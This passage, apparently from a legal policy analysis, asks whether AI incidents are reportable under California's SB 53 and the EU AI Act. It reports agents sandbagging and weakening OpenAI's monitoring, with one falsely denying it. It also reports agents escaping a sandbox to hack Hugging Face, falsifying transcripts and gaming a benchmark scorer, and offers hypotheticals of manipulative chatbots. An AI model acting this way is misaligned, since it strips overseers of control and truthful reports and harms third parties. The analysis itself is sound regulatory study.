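Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is more dangerous because it makes a capable model look harmless. If a model deliberately gives wrong answers in a test of hacking ability, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. All five conditions could then hold. But a low score alone doesn't show whether the underperformance was deliberate, and the developer has no duty to report until it discovers that it was. One way to find out is to read the model's reasoning, which has become harder with Astra. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model sometimes avoided detection by strategically underperforming, but this was in adversarial tests about evading monitoring, which the clause probably excludes. Developers may therefore seldom discover the kind of deception that best fits the clause in time to report it.

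A false report to a user is far more common. In 2025, OpenAI listed pretending to have completed a task among the most frequent failures of its models in use. When the user is a customer, the clause does not apply because the model has not deceived its developer. When the user is one of the developer's own employees, the clause applies only if the false report also helps to subvert controls or monitoring, which a made-up summary of a sales spreadsheet would not do.

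OpenAI's disclosure of 20 October 2026 is a much closer case. According to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, two agents on internal coding tasks weakened a system for detecting misbehaviour, and one later falsely denied doing so. This was ordinary engineering work for OpenAI staff, so the events took place outside an evaluation and any deception was against the developer. The agents also plainly impaired OpenAI's monitoring.

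It is less clear whether they used deception *to* impair the monitoring. The denial came after the damage, so that lie cannot have caused it. A regulator could reply that the lie might have kept the monitoring from being restored, which would also subvert it. The other agent is not reported to have denied anything, so the argument against it would have to rest on what it left out of its account to the user.

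OpenAI's staff and statements differ on whether the behaviour was intentional. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the agent "lied", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, which draws on a report in The Verge. But Gulf News' *OpenAI reveals how its own AI agents bypassed safety monitoring* stresses that the findings do not establish deliberate deception. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI is investigating whether its models tend to evade monitoring and look for justifications. It has also suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

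The outward test would make this uncertainty less important. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has seen several other cases of agents starting work with monitoring turned off, which begins to look like a pattern. However, only one of the two agents described in detail is known to have made a false denial, and a pattern of weakened monitoring does not necessarily involve deception.

The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the main obstacle to treating either incident as reportable. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave neither incident its highest severity rating and listed no outside parties as affected. But OpenAI had already placed Astra at "Critical", its highest level for cyber abilities, and a model with those abilities becomes more dangerous when its developer cannot see what it is doing. That argument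 is reasonable, but it would probably not persuade a company that these coding jobs had materially raised the risk of a disaster on SB 53's scale. OpenAI could defend a decision not to report, though a more cautious developer could defend reporting the same facts.

No report to Cal OES about either incident is publicly known, but OpenAI may have filed one, since the public cannot see such reports. For the incident that OpenAI discovered on 6 October, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 21 October, the day after the company published its account. Publication would not have satisfied a duty to report to Cal OES, but it gave the state information that California's Attorney General cited when he sued OpenAI in November, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

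## Serious incidents under the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024, makes events reportable according to the harm they lead to, regardless of whether the model deceived anyone or a person was supervising it. The Act therefore avoids much of the difficulty with California's wording, but it has no counterpart to the deception clause. It also leaves largely unclear how serious some kinds of harm must be before an event is reportable, and a voluntary code of practice only partly fills that gap.

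### Two duties with one definition

Article 55 of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A provider is roughly what the American laws call a developer. Systemic risk is, broadly, a danger specific to the most capable models that could have a significant effect across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

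Under Article 55(1)(c), these providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority. A general-purpose coding agent is not normally a high-risk system, so Article 55 matters more for hacking by agents.

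In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The duty to report serious incidents is in effect postponed to the same dates, because it can't apply until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still shows the original start date of 2 August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives the December 2027 date for a related duty to assess effects on fundamental rights.

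### Four kinds of harm

Both duties use the definition in Article 3(49), which draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) reproduces. The term covers an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system if it "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a "serious and irreversible" disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
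- a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the AI Act, one death is enough to make an incident serious, which is far below California's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The Act sets no monetary threshold for property damage, so the provider has to judge what counts as serious.

The word "irreversible" narrows the infrastructure category. If an agent cuts off a city's electricity for six hours and engineers then restore it, a provider could argue that the disruption was reversible. Harm to people or businesses during the outage might still qualify under another category.

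The fundamental-rights category has no such qualification, so read literally it could cover the unlawful handling of a single person's data. Providers would be unlikely to report every such case, and regulators probably would not want them to.

The definition refers to an AI *system*, although Article 55 applies to providers of *models*. Under the Act, a model is a component of a system, which also has other parts, such as an interface. An agent that can browse the web and run code is therefore a system. The definition is harder to apply when a thief copies a model's weights from a server, because nothing has malfunctioned. The theft would have to count as an "incident", a word the definition uses but the Act does not define.

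### Cause and conduct

The words "directly or indirectly" extend the definition to harm that results from a human decision influenced by the AI system. If an agent switches off a hospital's cooling system and a patient dies, the link is direct. The link is indirect if the agent gives an engineer a false temperature reading that leads the engineer to switch the system off, but the definition still covers the death.

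The Act does not set a limit on how small an AI system's contribution to harm can be and still count. Suppose a chatbot corrects the grammar in a fraudster's email, and the fraud later ruins a small company. The fraudster could easily have managed without the chatbot, so a sensible regulator would disregard such a minor contribution, though the text leaves room to argue otherwise.

California's definition combines outcomes with descriptions of what the model did. The table compares the results, assuming the events happen in the EU and both laws apply to the developer.

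| Event | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised agent steals $40 million from a bank | No on the full-outcome reading; possibly on the lesser-harm reading | Probably, as serious harm to property |
| A criminal supervises an agent's attack on a power grid, and 60 people die | Probably not | Yes |
| An agent disables its developer's monitoring and lies about it, but no harm follows | Only if the deception clause's condition on catastrophic risk is met | No |
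| An outsider steals a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | No | Arguable |

The power-grid case shows the main advantage of a causal test. The EU reporting duty applies whether or not a criminal approved each step, and nobody has to attribute a state of mind to a hypothetical human defendant.

The disadvantage is that the harm has to happen first, without even the exception that California makes for deception.

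### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act does not set a deadline in days for reports under Article 55. The deadlines are in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted the Code, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act.

Commitment 9 of that chapter covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". Signatories must look for incidents as well as report them. They must review sources such as police reports, news coverage, social media and incident databases, and make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents to them. This partly addresses the problem that a developer with weak monitoring has less to report.

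The first report must give, as far as the signatory knows:

- when the incident began and ended;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved, and what material exists on its role;
- what the signatory has done or intends to do;
- anything it recommends that the authorities do.

A later report must add a root cause analysis, including the model's inputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. It must also describe related patterns, which can include data on near misses. California's law does not expressly require either.

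The signatory must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution, and keep its records for at least five years. Arnold and Llerena recommend a similar arrangement.

The deadline for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to. Latham & Watkins summarise the similar scale that Article 73 uses for high-risk systems.

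| Result | Code of Practice | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement |

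Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. If an agent breaks into a company on 1 June and the developer learns on 20 June that the agent used its model, the developer must report a serious breach by 25 June. A reasonably likely suspicion of a causal link between the model and the breach is enough to require a report. The Code allows later reports only in "exceptional circumstances".

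### Cyberattacks and copied weights

Three of the Code's four deadlines correspond to harms in Article 3(49). The exception is the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, because the Act's definition doesn't mention cybersecurity. The Code can be read in two ways on this point.

On the narrower reading, the five-day rule only sets a deadline. A breach is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the Act's four harms, and the signatory then has five days to report it instead of 15. The Code's glossary supports this reading because it gives the Act's definitions priority wherever the two conflict. A voluntary code also seems a poor way to add a fifth kind of harm to a statute.

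On the broader reading, signatories have agreed to report any serious cybersecurity breach. The measure lists such breaches alongside deaths and infrastructure failures as results that require a report, and does not require any further harm. Copying model weights also rarely injures anyone by itself, so the drafters had little reason to mention it unless they wanted it reported.

The narrower reading is legally stronger, but a cautious signatory would follow the broader one. A company that did not report an escaped model could defend its reading of the glossary but might struggle to explain to the AI Office why it had made the commitment.

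The Code's description of copied weights is broad, covering "access or transfer" by the model or by an unauthorised actor. It therefore includes an intruder who opens the secure storage but leaves without a copy, and a model that sends its own weights to a rented server for any reason.

### A listed risk is not yet an incident

The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, and harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale or in high-stakes decisions.

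A signatory must test for and reduce each listed risk, but not every event related to that risk is reportable. For example, the agent that opened its own cloud account to finish a task is relevant when assessing loss of control, since its developer could not easily have shut it down there. But nobody was harmed, so the event is not a serious incident.

It might be a near miss, a term that the Code uses but the Act does not. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that other parts of the Code require a signatory to reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that a risk is no longer acceptable. Near misses can also require the signatory to update its Model Report, in which it explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. The AI Office may therefore eventually learn of a near miss through the developer's own risk assessment,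 but the developer would not have to report it within a few days.

The Code handles deception in the same way. It defines deception by a pattern of outward behaviour, not by intention, and expressly includes a model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. However, the definition affects how signatories must test their models, not what they must report. For instance, OpenAI's disclosure in October 2026 that two agents had weakened its internal monitoring described no harm to outsiders that would clearly meet Article 3(49).

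### An agent that copies a company's data

Suppose an agent breaks into a manufacturer's network, copies the manufacturer's files to a server that the agent's developer controls, and stops. Nobody is hurt, and the factory keeps running.

The categories on health and infrastructure do not apply. Even if the manufacturer supplied parts to a power station, copying files would not have disrupted the station's operation.

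Whether the event falls into the fundamental-rights category depends on what the files contain. If they include staff medical records, the event may have led to a breach of EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance For Serious AI Incidents* (2025) notes that the Commission lists privacy violations as an example. The developer might argue that it never decided to collect the records and that the manufacturer had protected them properly, so neither company breached an obligation. The definition requires a breach but does not specify whose. With thousands of medical records on the developer's server, reporting is the safer course and probably the correct one.

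If the files contain only product designs, the remaining category is serious harm to property. The manufacturer still has its originals, and the Act, unlike California's law, does not specify whether harm to intangible property, such as the secrecy of a design, counts. The cost of investigating the break-in and rebuilding the network is a stronger basis for a report, especially if it runs into millions of euros. If the manufacturer spends €20,000 on this work and the developer deletes the only stolen copy, the harm probably isn't serious.

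A signatory of the Code has a further reason to report the break-in, because it is a cyberattack and, on the broader reading of the five-day rule, a serious breach is reportable whatever the files contain. On the narrower reading, a developer whose agent copied only product designs could reasonably conclude that it owed no report, even though the agent had hacked a third party.

### Official guidance and the companies that signed

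The Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 explains the definition of a serious incident, but only for high-risk systems under Article 73. Freshfields notes that it expressly leaves out the duty on general-purpose models. The Commission intended to develop the guidance further during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

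Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes a template that the Commission issued on 4 November 2025 for providers of general-purpose models. Its fields follow the Code's list of information. The template helps a company that has already decided to report, but is much less help in deciding whether to report.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not listed. A company that does not sign is still bound by Article 55 if its model has systemic risk, but it must show compliance in another way and has not committed to the Code's deadlines.

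### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The duty in Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. A provider that breaks the rules now faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, far more than California's maximum penalty for a violation.

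The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes one set of questions about security, external testing and monitoring after release, sent to developers including some of the most advanced. Another set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could reveal incidents that developers have not reported.

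Between 11 May and 2 July, AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone could edit, as a message board. According to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026), four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, and some of the agents tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit flaws in the site's security. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report.

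Hennis doubts that OpenAI had to send a report. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, no published account identified a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, and messages on a dormant wiki fall well short of serious harm to property. He suggests that OpenAI reported anyway because it had just promised to disclose more, and because the Code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI treated the attempts to exploit security flaws as a serious breach under the Code. The Commission has not disclosed when the report arrived or which provision it came under, so outsiders can't tell whether it was on time.

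OpenAI did not file a formal report on another event, known as the RubyGems incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, and that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to be reportable. If a company reports one doubtful case but not another, the regulator learns something about the company's choices but can't assume that the reported incident was worse.

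In October, the Commission confirmed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents attacked outside organisations during tests, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. This raised the question of whether the Act applies to testing. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some legal experts conclude that incidents during internal tests fall outside the Act.

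A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a different view. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but it considers that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115* gives this view some support, because it says the reporting duty arises when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. However, a recital explains a law without creating obligations, so it cannot override the exclusion. The Commission's better argument may be that an agent attacking a third party's live servers is no longer part of a test in any ordinary sense.

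The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed, according to Uuk's newsletter. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that the companies had been filing incident reports but that these gave no overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

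Virkkunen said that formal investigations were possible. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups urge EU leaders to go further and use the full range of powers, including fines and removing models from the market. The groups also call on the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare about their own models. That capacity would also help the AI Office check incident reports, since it otherwise depends on each provider's account of what its model did and how much harm followed.

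## Manipulating people: the European prohibition and risk category

The incident definitions in California, New York and Illinois cover a model that deceives its developer, but not one that manipulates its users or the public. If a chatbot talked thousands of people out of their savings, its developer would probably have no duty to report this unless, among other conditions, the losses exceeded $1 billion. In the EU, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, and the Code of Practice lists "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks that signatories must assess. Neither makes manipulation itself reportable, so it is usually reportable only if it leads to one of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident.

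### What Article 5 prohibits

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers every kind of AI system, including general-purpose chatbots. Companies that supply or use a prohibited system face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A system is prohibited only if it meets all of the ban's conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain these conditions but do not bind the courts.

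The prohibition applies only to systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The Act defines none of these terms, so the descriptions here come from the guidelines. Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, such as an image shown too briefly for a viewer to notice. Manipulative techniques undermine people's free choice, often by exploiting a cognitive bias or a personal weakness. The target may be aware of the pressure and still be unable to resist it. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed tighter definitions while legislators were still negotiating the text.

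The technique must also have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. A technique distorts behaviour in this way if it appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The European Commission normally considers the effect on an average member of the targeted group, a test borrowed from consumer law. When a system tailors its approach to one person, a regulator can consider the effect on that person instead.

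Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can affect someone other than the person manipulated. A bruise would not normally be enough, but a serious injury would. The number of people harmed, their vulnerability and how long the harm lasts also matter.

### Techniques that nobody intended

The European Commission says the ban can apply even if nobody planned the manipulation, although the word "purposefully" suggests otherwise. A provider's intention to distort behaviour is sufficient but not necessary, because the Act also covers techniques that have that effect. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* agrees that the ban applies without any intention to manipulate.

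The ban can therefore apply when a model learns to manipulate people during training, even if nobody intended it. The model may learn this from examples in its training data, or from people's ratings of its answers if manipulative answers score well.

The European Commission would not apply the ban to manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider took appropriate precautions against likely significant harm. Similarly, a chatbot that invents a fact may not be using a deceptive technique, particularly if its provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive settings such as health care and elections.

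This shifts much of the argument from intention to precautions, which a regulator can examine through test records and design documents. But the guidelines do not set how often a behaviour must recur before it stops being incidental. A developer that finds the same flattery in one conversation out of 500 could describe it as incidental or not.

One of the European Commission's examples of deception is a system that recognises an evaluation, suspends its bad behaviour and resumes it afterwards. California's deception clause might cover this, but only if the conduct demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The European ban has a much lower threshold, a reasonable likelihood of significant harm, but breaking the ban does not automatically create a duty to report.

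### Separating manipulation from persuasion

The ban does not apply to lawful persuasion. According to the European Commission, persuaders are open about their aims and give people relevant, accurate information that they are able to evaluate. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Consent can also matter. For example, a language course may use subliminal techniques if learners know about them and agree.

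The guidelines describe persuasion as aligning the interests of both sides, but few people would call an honest charity appeal manipulative, even though donors end up poorer. Openness is a better test, although a salesman can be open about his commission and still frighten a customer into buying.

Experiments can measure how much a conversation changes people's views, but this does not establish whether it changed them fairly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June 2026 and since revised, compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers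 did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The table gives each human group's effect compared with the control group, and the AI models' lead over that group, in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
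| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. Further coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, did not close the gap, but limiting the AI to human-length messages at human speed did. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without that limit and about 12 with it. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

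None of this is evidence of manipulation in the sense of Article 5. The researchers instructed the models to persuade people with information, did not test whether participants could still make an informed decision, and put no more than £1 at stake. The participants were paid volunteers, who may respond differently from people who would not choose to have such a conversation. The AI's effect on opinions also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on giving.

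The results make the Commission's distinction harder to apply. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. An investigator therefore can't rely on users to notice deception and would have to check the transcript. Telling people they are talking to a machine, which another part of the AI Act requires, may not help much either. The researchers cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

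A transcript with no false claims might not rule out manipulation. The European Commission notes that, in consumer law, accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision, and hardly anyone could check 37 claims in 14 minutes. Volume alone should probably not count as manipulation, since a well-prepared human expert can also overwhelm a layperson. The case for manipulation is stronger if the developer knows that many of the claims are false.

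### A risk to assess, but seldom an event to report

The Code of Practice lists persuasion, along with deception and personalised targeting, as a means of harmful manipulation, according to the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It gives particular weight to multi-turn conversations and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

This breadth suits a risk assessment, because a developer testing a model does not know who will use its persuasive ability or for what. A signatory could run experiments like those of Hackenburg and colleagues and treat the results as evidence of risk, even though nobody had done anything unlawful. But the signatory also decides how much risk is acceptable. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* criticised an earlier draft for leaving providers so much room for subjective judgement, citing large-scale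 harmful manipulation as an example.

Whether manipulation is reportable depends more on its consequences than on the method of influence. Serious harm to health is reportable, and the Code expressly includes mental health. If a model persuades someone to hand over their life savings, that could count as serious harm to property.

A lawyer could also argue that breaking Article 5 is reportable in itself. A serious incident can be a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, and the European Commission describes the ban as protecting human dignity and autonomy. Because the ban covers likely harm as well as actual harm, this argument would make some manipulation reportable before it hurt anyone. The reading is reasonable, but few developers are likely to adopt it voluntarily, since they would be reporting their own violation of a rule that carries the Act's highest fines.

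Political influence is especially unlikely to be reportable, even though the Code's description of harmful manipulation mentions damage to democratic processes. If agents used misleading claims to shift the opinions of a million voters by two points, nobody would be injured or lose property, and the developer might not be able to identify a specific obligation that the campaign had breached.

### A flattering chatbot and a false solicitor

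Suppose a man who has recently lost his job talks to a general-purpose chatbot every night. He says he wants to stop taking his medication for bipolar disorder. The chatbot praises his self-knowledge and agrees that his psychiatrist has never understood him. He stops taking the medication three weeks later, and within a month he is in hospital.

The flattery could be manipulative because it exploited the man's distress, even though it was not subliminal and the chatbot may not have told him anything false. The European Commission gives a similar example of a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise dangerously. The ban can apply to that chatbot even if its provider never intended the behaviour. In the man's case, the developer's best defence would be that it had trained and tested the model to prevent such flattery, and that the flattery was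 incidental. It might also argue that he would have stopped taking the medication anyway.

The defence about precautions does not apply to the reporting duty, which depends on whether the system led, directly or indirectly, to serious harm to his health. A developer could therefore comply with the ban and still have to report the incident.

In the second example, a small firm asks an agent to collect a debt from a customer. The agent writes to the customer's bookkeeper under an invented name, claims to be a solicitor and warns her that she will be personally liable unless the money arrives that day. She pays €8,000 from her savings. This resembles a UK test in which an agent pressured a software maintainer.

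Using a false identity is clearly a deceptive technique. The ban can apply even though the firm did not ask for the lie. Whether losing €8,000 is significant harm depends partly on the bookkeeper's circumstances, and it is also uncertain whether the loss is serious enough to be reportable as harm to property. If she phones her manager instead of paying, the ban may still apply because significant harm was likely, but the event is then probably only a near miss, which the developer does not have to report.

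### Who would notice

The man trusts the chatbot and sees nothing to complain about. His doctors know that he stopped his medication but may never ask about the chatbot. The developer may have the transcripts but does not know that he is in hospital. If another company built the chatbot using the developer's model, the developer may not have the transcripts either, and the other company has no duty to report under Article 55 unless it provides such a model itself.

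The bookkeeper knows that someone threatened her, but she thinks it was a human solicitor. If she goes to the police, she will probably describe an ordinary fraud. The firm that used the agent may see only that the customer's debt has been paid.

The Code's requirement to look for incidents helps a little, but a developer may first learn of such a case from a lawsuit or a newspaper. The reporting period starts only then, so a report could arrive many months after the harm and still be on time.

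California's separate law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services, and describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. This duty applies even if nobody is hurt, and it does not require anyone to trace a harm back to a conversation or decide whether a chatbot manipulated a user. However, the figures cover only cases in which the operator's system recognised a crisis. The man who stopped his medication would probably not appear in them, and an operator whose chatbot missed every warning sign would report zero referrals.

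## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 tested against the definitions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena call this the first known case of unreleased AI systems carrying out a cyber incident on their own. A California official told legislators that it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. He was clearly right about the three categories that require harm. Whether the incident fell under the deception clause is less clear, because evidence that agents had falsified records became public only after he spoke.

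### From the test to the disclosure

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking. The agents worked in sandboxes but could fetch software packages from an internal server they all shared. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold in a version with more safeguards, and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the research model was responsible for most of the intrusion.

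Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes on the package server, and by 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the package server had failed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, added restrictions and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

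The attack and its disclosure took another two weeks:

- On 8 and 9 July, agents set up a new message board on the package server and got back onto the internet through a flaw that nobody had known about.
- On 10 July, they found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online.
- Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on Hugging Face's live servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.
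- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous agent.
- On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its own systems. The next day it compared evidence with Hugging Face and concluded that its agents were probably responsible.
- On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced this publicly.

Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. The agents read some private datasets, but OpenAI said it found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face customers' data. Nobody was hurt, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited.

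### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Their 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

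The early explanation was that the agents wanted the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were trying to pass the test, but say they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct final answer to any task without solving it. They expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained this way, and they wanted to defeat that check, which OpenAI had never set up.

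The same expectation led agents to falsify their transcripts, which list the commands they run and the results they receive. Some agents developed a way to show one command in the transcript while running another. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. All the examples they saw were small trials, such as making a harmless command appear to return a marker word. They could not rule out having missed more skilful falsification.

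Whenever agents wrote down why they wanted to alter transcripts, they said it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. They showed little interest in hiding this reasoning, so anyone who read it could have discovered the plan. Many also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but joined in to help the other agents.

These findings have considerable limits, most of them set by OpenAI. The investigators could examine only seven agreed questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. They could not assess the May activity, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of the company's safeguards or the quality of its response. They spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the research model. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI to read them, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

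OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who state that they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that some of their editorial decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that such an inquiry would be independent only if investigators had access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board.

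The restrictions leave a gap in the evidence on how badly OpenAI's controls failed and when the company knew enough for a reporting deadline to begin. The public depends largely on OpenAI's own account to answer both legal questions.

### What California's emergency office decided

On 10 August, the Assembly's privacy committee and its select committee on cybersecurity held a joint hearing. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

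The discussion focused on harm. The background paper for the hearing, California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarised reportable incidents as those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out the deception clause, the only one with a realistic chance of applying. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, complained of "gaping holes" in the law and cited the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, said that terms such as loss of control had both technical and legal meanings, and declined to classify the event until the company had finished investigating.

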